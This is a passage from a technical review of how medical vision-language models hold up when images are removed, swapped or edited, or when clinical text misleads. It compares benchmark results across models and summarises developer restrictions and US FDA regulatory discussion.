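On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, the fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-Med did at least as well on the patient groups left out of fine-tuning, with an average relative robustness above 100%. This is weak evidence that LLaVA-Med treats patient groups equally, because with the lighter fine-tuning methods its average closed-ended accuracy was only 61% before the shift, and accuracy that close to guessing can't fall much further. Without fine-tuning, LLaVA-Med was barely usable, scoring 51% on men and 50% on women, but its relative robustness was still 97%.

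The patient groups also differ in their correct answers. A version of LLaVA-Med fine-tuned with (IA)³ but without images scored 60% on patients over 60 and 34% on those under 40. Since this model received no X-rays, the difference must come from the questions and their answers. Younger patients probably have fewer findings, so "no" is correct more often. The version with images scored 58% on the older group and 74% on the younger, a relative robustness of about 130%, but a model that tended to answer "no" would also improve on younger patients without interpreting their X-rays any better.

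### How much the fine-tuned models gain from the image

Kahl and colleagues used two baselines that ignore the image. One is the model fine-tuned on the questions and answers alone. The other gives each test question its most common answer in the training set. The table shows LLaVA-Med's average accuracy on unshifted closed-ended questions with the lighter methods. Some averages are calculated from the results for each method.

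| Dataset | With images | Without images | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 86% | 60% | 69% |
| OVQA | about 84% | 72% | 74% |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | 61% | 55–60% | – |

On OVQA, including the image added only about 12 points, and a simple lookup did slightly better than the model without images. The lookup can do this because OVQA's 13,492 training questions include only 960 different ones. It also reached 69% on SLAKE, even though Liu and colleagues had tried to balance that dataset's answers. LLaVA-Med's advantage over the best text-only method on SLAKE was therefore about 17 points rather than 26.

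MIMIC-CXR-VQA has much more varied questions, so repetition can't explain the small gain there. Kahl and colleagues suggest that the image encoder lacks the detailed knowledge that chest X-rays require. This fits LLaVA-Med's design, since its encoder learned from general images.

The researchers call for datasets on which models score poorly without the image. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a large set of questions about CT and MRI scans, comes close, because models without the image score only slightly above random guessing on its multiple-choice questions. Without the image, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen", so it was right about nearly all the normal scans and wrong about most of the abnormal ones.

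### Whether medical training helps

LLaVA-Med and LLaVA performed similarly once Kahl and colleagues had fine-tuned both on the same data. Their answers tied on 64% to 90% of the questions, depending on the dataset and question type. LLaVA-Med won slightly more often on SLAKE and OVQA, and LLaVA won slightly more often on MIMIC's closed-ended questions. Fine-tuning may have taught LLaVA much of what LLaVA-Med had already learned, so these results are weak evidence of how the models compare as released.

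McLaughlin and colleagues compared the same two models without further training, along with the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma. Besides the pneumonia test, the models had to detect brain tumours on MRI, melanoma in photographs of skin, and invasive breast cancer on tissue slides. Each task again had 100 balanced images and six versions of the question. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when the models were told to answer in one word.

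| Task | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 60 | 79 | 69 | 58 |
| Pneumonia | 45 | 70 | 56 | 50 |
| Skin cancer | 32 | 58 | 50 | 49 |
| Breast cancer | 41 | 51 | 51 | 51 |

MedGemma did better than Gemma on every task, while LLaVA-Med did no better than LLaVA on any. One possible reason is that Google retrained MedGemma's image encoder on medical images, while LLaVA-Med's stayed frozen. Gemma's scores are low partly because it often refused to answer, and a refusal counts as a failure. Of the questions it answered, it got about 59% right for pneumonia and 52% for breast cancer, so MedGemma's real advantage is smaller than the gap in the table.

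Removing the instruction to answer in one word reversed the ranking in both pairs. The table gives averages over the four tasks, in percent.

| Model | Correct, one word | Refused, one word | Correct, free answer | Refused, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 45 | 22 | 45 | 20 |
| MedGemma | 68 | 1 | 36 | 38 |
| LLaVA | 58 | 0 | 17 | 72 |
| LLaVA-Med | 52 | 0 | 47 | 11 |

When the models could answer freely, Gemma did better than MedGemma and LLaVA-Med did better than LLaVA, mainly because refusals rose sharply for MedGemma and LLaVA. A study that used only one answer format could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about either pair.

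McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether the models knew more than the question format let them show. They asked the models to describe each image, then had GPT-5.1 diagnose from the description. Gemma's F1 score on skin cancer rose from 42 to 65. But a model that answers "yes" to every image in a balanced set scores 67, so the score may have risen only because the refusals stopped. On breast cancer, the models stayed close to chance.

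The evidence from chest X-rays is also mixed. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports 58.2% accuracy for MedGemma-1.5-4B, only about 3 points more than a text-only MedGemma without access to the X-rays. Answering "no" every time would score 52.0%. The general-purpose Gemma-4-26B scored 68.8%, but it is much larger than MedGemma-1.5-4B, so the difference between them can't be attributed to medical training.

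### Images of rare anatomy

Some patients have unusual anatomy that is easy to see. About 1 in 500 people have a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined, and about 1 in 10,000 have their organs in mirror-image positions. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested whether VLMs notice such differences or give the answer that would be right for most people.

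The benchmark pairs each of 100 images of unusual anatomy with a typical image and asks the same question about both. The 34 questions are simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. Because the correct answer differs between the two images, a model that always gave the textbook answer would score 100% on the typical images and 0% on the unusual ones.

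The table shows results, as percentages, for three medical students and eight of the 25 models. The last two columns show the share of unusual images that got the textbook answer and the relative robustness, calculated from the two accuracy scores.

| Reader | Typical images | Unusual images | Textbook answer on unusual images | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2 | 83.0 | 11.7 | 91 |
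| GPT-5 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 49.1 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 49 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1 | 26.0 | 69.0 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0 | 18.0 | 76.0 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 84 |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 | 47 |
| MedMO-8B Next | 56.9 | 24.0 | 53.0 | 42 |
| Lingshu-7B | 42.9 | 11.1 | 36.0 | 26 |

Most of the models' errors on unusual images were answers that would be correct for typical ones. When a patient had a single fused kidney, for example, the models counted two kidneys 96% of the time. Most of Lingshu's errors, however, were other wrong answers.

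Gemma 3 has the highest relative robustness of these models, but only because it did so poorly on typical images. MedGemma, its medical counterpart, scored 26 points higher on typical images and 4 points lower on unusual ones. In this pair, medical training seems to have helped the model recognize normal anatomy but not exceptions to it.

Image quality is unlikely to explain the gap, because the gap remained when Mayer and colleagues degraded both sets of images equally. Larger models did not score much better on the unusual images. Qwen3-VL scored 25.0% with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% with 235 billion. More reasoning changed the scores of three leading models by at most 4 points. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised the scores of seven of eight models by 4 to 14 points and lowered the score of the eighth by 6. When the prompt allowed "Unsure", the models chose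 it for only 2.5% of the unusual images on average.

The wording of the prompt could outweigh the image. In one test, the prompt included a hint that the anatomy was probably unusual and a specific suggested answer. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on the unusual images, where the suggestion was correct, and fell from 80% to 42% on the typical images, where it was wrong. A mistaken note in a patient's referral could mislead a model in the same way.

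The benchmark is small, and some questions have only a few images, so the results for individual conditions are uncertain. The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Simple counting questions don't directly test whether a model would harm a patient.

Mayer and colleagues therefore wrote questions about clinical decisions for 70 of the images, such as whether one newborn care team is enough for a delivery when the ultrasound shows twins or triplets. GPT-5 was right on 88.6% of the unusual cases but only 22.9% of the typical ones. It tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct only when the anatomy was unusual. Its average over the two groups was about 56%, close to the 50% it would have scored by choosing that option every time.

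## Frontier general-purpose models under stress tests

The leading general-purpose models score far higher than LLaVA-Med on medical benchmarks, but they also answer many of the questions correctly without the image. In a Microsoft study from September 2025, GPT-5 scored 80.89% on a set of published diagnostic puzzles with their images and 67.56% without them. This is better evidence that the questions contain clues than that the model is fragile. Misleading text lowered accuracy much more. In a study from May 2026, GPT-5's accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 83% to 18% when the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. In tests from autumn 2026, newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported findings that an image did not show.

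### Removing the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on multiple-choice puzzles from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each puzzle pairs a short case description with one or more images. The models answered 743 NEJM and 1,141 JAMA questions with and without the images. The study then repeated the comparison on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone, many of which ask only "What is the diagnosis?". The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models.

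| Model | NEJM, image | NEJM, no image | JAMA, image | JAMA, no image | Image-dependent, image | Image-dependent, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

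The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored only 33% on NEJM when given the images. LLaVA-Med v1.5 scored 29% on the full NEJM set and 23% on JAMA. Random guessing among NEJM's five options would score 20%.

The losses on JAMA are small mostly because of the test itself. Three clinicians rated how much each benchmark depends on its images and judged that most JAMA questions can be answered from the text.

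GPT-5 correctly answered 66 of the 175 image-dependent questions (37.71%) without the images, while guessing would get about 35 right. That difference is too large to be luck. The puzzles are available online, so the models may have memorized some of the answers during training. The answer options may also contain clues.

GPT-4o scored lowest without the images, at 3.4%, but it behaved best because it often refused to answer. The benchmark counted each refusal as an error. A model's score can therefore drop sharply after image removal because the model is cautious, or drop only slightly because it guesses well.

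### Changing the answer options

To find out what the models were relying on, Gu and colleagues changed the answer options in the same 175 questions. They reordered the options, replaced wrong ones with irrelevant ones from other questions, or replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". They always kept the correct answer. All scores are percentages.

| Options | GPT-5, no image | GPT-5, image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | o3, no image | o3, image |
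|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7 | 66.3 | 37.1 | 67.4 | 37.7 | 61.7 |
| Reordered | 32.0 | 70.9 | 33.1 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 64.0 |
| One wrong option replaced | 33.1 | 69.7 | 38.9 | 72.0 | 29.7 | 68.6 |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0 | 90.9 | 17.1 | 92.6 | 20.0 | 89.1 |
| One replaced with "Unknown" | 42.9 | 71.7 | 45.7 | 69.7 | 34.3 | 67.4 |

Reordering the answer options did little harm when the image was present. These three models improved slightly, GPT-4o's score barely changed, and o4-mini lost 3.4 points. Without the image, the three models lost 4 to 6 points, which Gu and colleagues attribute to learned answer positions. But each loss amounts to 7 to 11 questions after a single reshuffle, and the gains with the image were nearly as large. The team also doesn't report how often individual answers changed. The results therefore only weakly support the abstract's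 claim that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes".

Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to exactly chance when all four wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones. Its earlier advantage over guessing must therefore have come from the original set of options. That set may have identified a question the model had seen before, or the wrong options may have pointed to the right one by resembling it.

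Replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones also gives the best evidence that GPT-5 uses images. With the irrelevant options, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the image and 90.9% with it, a gain of about 71 points. With the original options, which were harder to tell apart, the image added about 29 points.

When the image was missing, "Unknown" was the honest answer. Offering it as an option still raised GPT-5's and Gemini's scores, by about as much as if the models had simply ruled it out. Only o3 lost accuracy, by 3.4 points.

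### Swapping the image and auditing the reasoning

For 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

Some of this loss looks like real brittleness. When the team swapped a picture of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, for one of porphyria, four of the five models still answered "dermatomyositis". But a model that had only memorized the original answers would have scored close to zero after the swap, and GPT-5's answers matched the new image about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that the new pictures, which came from an image search, may have been harder to diagnose than the originals, which a journal had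 chosen for a puzzle. Separate counts of how often each model kept the old answer and how often it chose a third option would show how much of the loss came from memorized answers.

The audit of reasoning covered about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The researchers also read the explanations and found correct answers justified by features that were not in the image, and early misreadings that later steps reinforced. They give examples of these failures but don't report how often they occurred.

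Gu and colleagues combine the first five tests into a robustness score that is hard to interpret. A model loses credit in the first test if its accuracy falls without the image, and in the second if its accuracy stays above guessing. The score also penalizes a model for improving when the wrong options are made irrelevant, even though this makes the questions easier.

### Describing images that were never sent

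In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without attaching any images. They defined the mirage rate as the share of replies that mention neither a missing image nor any uncertainty, which differs from Hao and Floresca's measure of the same name. The rate averaged more than 60%, and for most models it rose to between 90% and 100% when the team added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

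The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Diagnoses of disease, including heart attack and melanoma, outnumbered "normal" results and refusals. The team told the model that one image was attached, so the test imitates a failed upload rather than an obvious omission. The same models' public apps flagged the missing image more often, except when the message mentioned an attachment.

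Asadi and colleagues also calculated a mirage score for each benchmark by dividing accuracy without images by accuracy with them. The score averaged 70% to 80% across four models and six benchmarks. Guessing inflates this ratio. On a balanced yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70% with the image and guesses without it gets a mirage score of 71%.

The table shows results for two medical benchmarks with five options per question. The no-image accuracies and mirage scores come from the team's counts of correct answers. The last column gives accuracy after cleaning, which removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image.

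| Benchmark | Model | No image | Image | Mirage score | Image, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 39.1% |
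| MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 52.3% |

On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. These figures contradict the paper's statement that every model's accuracy without images exceeded its gain from them.

The cleaning step removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, including questions that models answered correctly by chance. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). Cleaning also biases the scores downward, because it keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. If GPT-5.1 gives the same answer to one of these questions with the image, it is wrong again, which helps explain how it could score below the 20% expected from guessing.

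The strongest evidence that questions can be answered without the images comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison does not measure medical skill, because the model had been trained on the benchmark's question style and the radiologists had not. It does show that many of the answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions.

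GPT-5.1 scored lower when researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess. They infer that the model works differently when it answers as if an image were present, and that benchmarks which screen questions by asking models to guess will miss some that models can answer without the image. But the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the change in format may explain part of the difference.

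*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a training-based explanation for why models ignore images. If the question predicts the answer almost as well as the question and image together, a model that ignores the image makes almost as few training errors as one that uses it. More data of the same kind would not change that. At test time, such a model in effect answers about the most likely image for the question. Across ten domains, including the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points, so a model's apparent dependence on images varies greatly with the test.

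### Swapping chest X-rays between patients

Replacing an X-ray with another patient's is a more direct test than removing it, because the model still receives a normal input. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, from June 2026, tested swaps with patients who had the same correct answer and swaps with patients who had the opposite one, and counted how many originally correct answers changed after each. A model that read every X-ray perfectly would change none of its answers after the first kind of swap and all of them after the second, so the difference between the two rates shows how closely the answers follow the finding. The table gives percentages for the five multimodal models and for RAD-DINO, an image-only classifier.

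| System | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to all 2,513 questions for which it gave a usable answer, so its answers stayed the same whether the new X-ray kept the finding or reversed it. This stability is a failure because the answer should change when the finding reverses. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it reversed. The other three multimodal models used the X-ray, but when a new X-ray made a previously correct answer wrong, each still gave the old answer about half the time.

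The same models reacted differently to a missing image and an irrelevant one. Gemma-4-26B refused every question about a finding when it received no image, and most of them when it received a photograph of a cat instead of the X-ray. Qwen3-VL kept 64% of its correct answers without an image, but it answered "no" every time when given the cat photograph or random noise.

On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. All eight systems in the study have downloadable weights, so these results do not cover the strongest commercial models of mid-2026.

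### Reordered brain scans and a hard diagnosis

In August 2026, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues published *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, which tests models on MRI scans instead of public benchmark questions. The scans came from 90 patients, 45 with glioblastoma (a cancer that starts in the brain) and 45 with a metastasis (a cancer that has spread there from elsewhere). Tissue examination had confirmed every diagnosis. Each model received all the slices of a scan and had to answer "GBM", "MET" or "UNSURE".

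The team then changed the order of the slices, the order in which the prompt named the two diagnoses, or the wording of the prompt, none of which affects the correct answer. In a final test, they removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, which made "UNSURE" the correct answer. T1CE scans use a contrast agent that highlights the tumour, and T2 scans mainly show fluid and swelling. The middle columns of the table show flip rates per patient, and all values are percentages.

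| Model | Scan | Original accuracy | Slices reversed | Slices shuffled | Labels swapped | Prompt reworded | Diagnosis given without tumour slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | T1CE | 72.2 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | T2 | 52.2 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T1CE | 80.0 | 11.1 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T2 | 63.3 | 21.1 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
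| Qwen3-VL-32B | T1CE | 60.0 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T2 | 45.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | T1CE | 63.6 | 23.9 | 19.3 | 59.1 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | T2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 67.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

The smallest rates are uncertain, since 3.3% is three patients. The researchers used settings that minimize random variation, but they do not report how often a model changed its answer when given the same request again.

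The significance of a flip depends on how hard the decision was. Close decisions flip most easily, as with MedGemma's yes-or-no margins in PSF-Med. Glioblastoma and metastasis can look very similar on MRI, and even conventional classifiers given expert-drawn tumour outlines were right in only 71% to 79% of cases. When a patient is near the boundary, a flip shows that the first answer was close to a guess and that the useful response would have been "UNSURE". A flip on an obvious case is a more serious fault, because the change in presentation has outweighed clear evidence.

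Several results suggest that many of the flips were close decisions. Flip rates were mostly higher on T2, where the models were less accurate. The models identified largely the same slices as showing the tumour regardless of slice order, so the flips seem to have come from classifying the lesion rather than finding it. In the four slice-order tests on T2, about 83% of GPT-5.4's flips changed a wrong or unsure answer to a correct one.

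MedGemma's flip rate on T1CE was 59.1% after the labels were swapped but only 19.3% after the prompt was reworded. The patients and the decision were the same in both tests, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The order of the two names must have shifted the model's scores much more than the rewording did. Accuracy would hardly have revealed the effect of the swap, because about 21 of the roughly 52 flips made a correct answer wrong and 22 made a wrong one correct. The other 9 answers became "UNSURE".

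The models also had to name the side of the brain with the tumour. Reversing the order of the slices does not mirror the images, so the correct side stays the same. Among the scans for which each model had originally named a side, GPT-5.4 switched between left and right on 15.1% of T1CE scans and 20.5% of T2 scans, while Gemini 2.5 Pro switched on 2.2% and 0%. GPT-5.4's switches are stronger evidence of brittleness than its changes of diagnosis, because the correct side is usually plain to see.

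Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model on T1CE, but it still named a cancer in 58.9% of cases after the tumour slices were removed and no tumour was visible. GPT-5.4 did so in 26.7%. The prompt offered "UNSURE" but presented every case as a choice between two cancers, which may have encouraged a diagnosis.

### Misleading clinical text

In practice, a model often receives an image together with notes from the patient's record. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, May 2026) tested what happens when the two conflict. The models classified 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, with clinical text accompanying each image. The researchers then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient in the opposite category. The table shows accuracy in percent.

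| Model | Matching text and image | Text replaced | Image replaced | Text alone | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 18 | 82 | 83 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 17 | 82 | 83 | 68 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 81 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78 | 20 | 78 | 78 | 50 |
| MedGemma | 76 | 28 | 72 | 81 | – |

The second and third columns measure nearly the same thing. In both, the text and the image support different answers. The correct answer follows the image when the text is replaced and appears to follow the text when the image is replaced, which is why the two scores add up to about 100. The small loss after an image swap and the large loss after a text swap therefore both reflect the models' tendency to follow the text.

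When given both an X-ray and text, GPT-5 relied almost entirely on the text. Its accuracy was 83% from the text alone and 67% from the X-ray alone, so the image did contain usable information. But when the X-ray was paired with text from the opposite category, accuracy fell to 18%, close to the roughly 17% expected if GPT-5 had ignored the image.

Part of this preference is reasonable. Every model with both scores did better with the text than with the image, and the correct labels come from radiology reports. The task also allowed only two answers, so a model could not report that the text and X-ray disagreed, as a careful radiologist would. The result still matters when a note is wrong or attached to the wrong patient.

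Irrelevant text harmed the strongest models much less than the smaller ones. With up to five unrelated reports added, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66%, and MedGemma 1.5 from 85% to 71%. The larger models could evidently discard information about another part of the body, but they had more trouble rejecting false information about the body part in question.

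*ModaLens* (September 2026) measured a related effect on 3,199 chest X-ray cases. Replacing the X-ray changed 10.28% of answers when the prompt had no report and 1.41% when it had one. Almost all the replacement images came from the same patient at another time, so many answers should have stayed the same. The sevenfold difference is more informative than either rate because both conditions used the same images. Placing the text before the image instead of after it raised the 1.41% rate to 2.84%.

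### Models from autumn 2026

The newest models are better at many visual tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) reports a September 2026 score of 86.0 for GPT-6 Astra on medical image understanding, compared with 79.7 for Claude Fable 5 and 78.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On microscopy and pathology, GPT-6 Astra scored 23.8, while dedicated models scored 57.1 and humans 82.0. These tests used unaltered images, so they measure the models' knowledge but not their robustness.

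GPT-6 Astra can also spot some faulty inputs. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could tell when two brain scans of different types were misaligned. On pairs of MRI scans, without any worked examples, GPT-6 Astra was right 91.3% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 76.3%, and MedGemma 1.5 50.0%, which is no better than guessing.

Two studies from November 2026 tested whether the newest models report findings that are not there. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used software to erase lesions from 219 medical images and fill the gap with matching tissue. As a control, the same software altered an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. A model that reads the image should stop reporting the lesion in the first version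 and keep reporting it in the second. Gurram's measure is the difference between the two:

evidence sensitivity gap = P(denies or refers | lesion erased) − P(denies or refers | control edit)

Here "refers" means the model passes the case to a doctor. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Without the control, a model could do well by denying a lesion whenever an image looked edited.

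On October 31, 2026, Gurram tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models answered 83% to 89% of questions correctly when the lesion was visible, but still reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions. Their evidence sensitivity gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47.

Those figures overstate the errors because the software did not always remove every sign of disease. Two trainee physicians who did not know which images were edited still reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, which is within the models' range. Colonoscopy is the only type of image for which the physicians' readings suggest that the erasures worked. The frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps on average, which is the strongest evidence in the study that current models report findings that the image does not support.

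Gurram also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. It reported 9.6% of the erased lesions as present overall, and 1% of the erased polyps. But on chest X-rays from an outside collection, it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax. Its first training stage had included only four positive images of that condition, and after retraining with more cases, it found 53 of 100. Gurram also tried 270 rules for deciding when a model should answer, deny or refer. None made the model better at telling erased lesions from intact ones, and the rules that seemed to help did so by making it more cautious in general.

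In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether one image can distort a model's reading of another. They paired 40 real chest X-rays with AI-generated photographs of patients. In a matched pair, the photograph shows a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggests, such as crusted chickenpox blisters when the X-ray shows a matching pneumonia. In a mismatched pair, the same person has a similar-looking but unrelated feature, such as ordinary acne. The table shows how often, in percent, each model described a significant abnormality that was not in the photograph.

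| Model | Mismatched, photo alone | Mismatched, photo and X-ray | Matched, photo alone | Matched, photo and X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 17.5 |

Adding a mismatched X-ray made all three models perform worse, and the findings they invented tended to fit the disease the X-ray suggested. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine birthmark when it saw only the photograph, but called it a bruise when it also saw an X-ray that suggested an injury. Matched X-rays reduced errors.

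Each group had 40 photographs, so the estimates are rough. GPT-6 Astra's errors rose from 15 to 23, and Gemini's increase on its own could be chance. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the answers. The prompt stated that both images came from the same patient, which makes it reasonable to look for a shared cause. The study also has no physicians' scores to show how often people would make the same mistake. Neither November study included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

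## What the measured gaps imply for clinical use

The robustness gaps are a good reason for a hospital to test a medical VLM on its own cases, but they do not show how many patients the model would harm, which also depends on how often poor inputs occur and whether anyone catches the errors. Microsoft rules out any clinical use of LLaVA-Med, and Google does not intend MedGemma's output to guide diagnosis directly. In the US, at least three generative products that draft X-ray or radiology reports have a special FDA status, but it does not permit their sale.

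### What the developers permit

In its catalogue entry for LLaVA-Med v1.5, Microsoft limits the model to research and reproducing published results, and puts "any deployed use case", commercial or not, out of scope. One reason, which bears directly on robustness, is that Microsoft evaluated the model only on a narrow set of benchmark tasks. It concludes that the model is unsuitable for any clinical setting. In the code repository, Li and colleagues also prohibit clinical use of any model trained on their data, so a hospital can't avoid the restriction by training its own model on that data. Microsoft restricts LLaVA-Rad to research too.

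Google doesn't rule out clinical use of MedGemma, but its model card describes the model as a starting point that developers must adapt and validate for a specific purpose. The model's outputs are "not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis" or treatment, and they need independent verification. Elsewhere in its documentation, Google says that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade". Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), anyone who distributes the model, or a version of it, must get a health regulator's authorization where the law requires it. Users are solely responsible for the output and must not use the model in a way that could make Google the "manufacturer" of a medical device.

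General-purpose products can have similar limits. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, OpenAI bars customers from using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images.

### What US and EU rules require

In the US, software that interprets medical images is usually a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but no FDA rule sets a maximum robustness gap. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 1,430 authorized AI devices from 1995 to 2025, 76.5% of them in radiology. All but 54 were authorized through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

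The FDA is still deciding how to evaluate generative models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The comment period ended on October 19 and drew hundreds of submissions, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

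The tests proposed in the FDA's discussion paper overlap with the benchmarks. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, the tests include repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in input order and results by patient subgroup. False confidence and excessive refusals would both count as safety failures. Makers would test the finished product, since results for the underlying model alone may not carry over. Innolitics' list of robustness tests does not mention degraded images, which matter at least as much as paraphrases for a device that reads scans.

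According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device makers, favours this approach because a study before launch covers only one version of a product. But monitoring protects poorly against missed diagnoses, because a miss may stay hidden until the patient gets worse. Monitoring would have to include regular expert review of sampled cases, one of the options in the paper.

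The FDA has cleared related products, though apparently not a generative model that drafts radiology reports. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, a device that uses a language model for conversation with the user but a fixed protocol for decisions. In September 2026 it cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026), which uses a large pretrained model to detect and locate suspected abnormalities.

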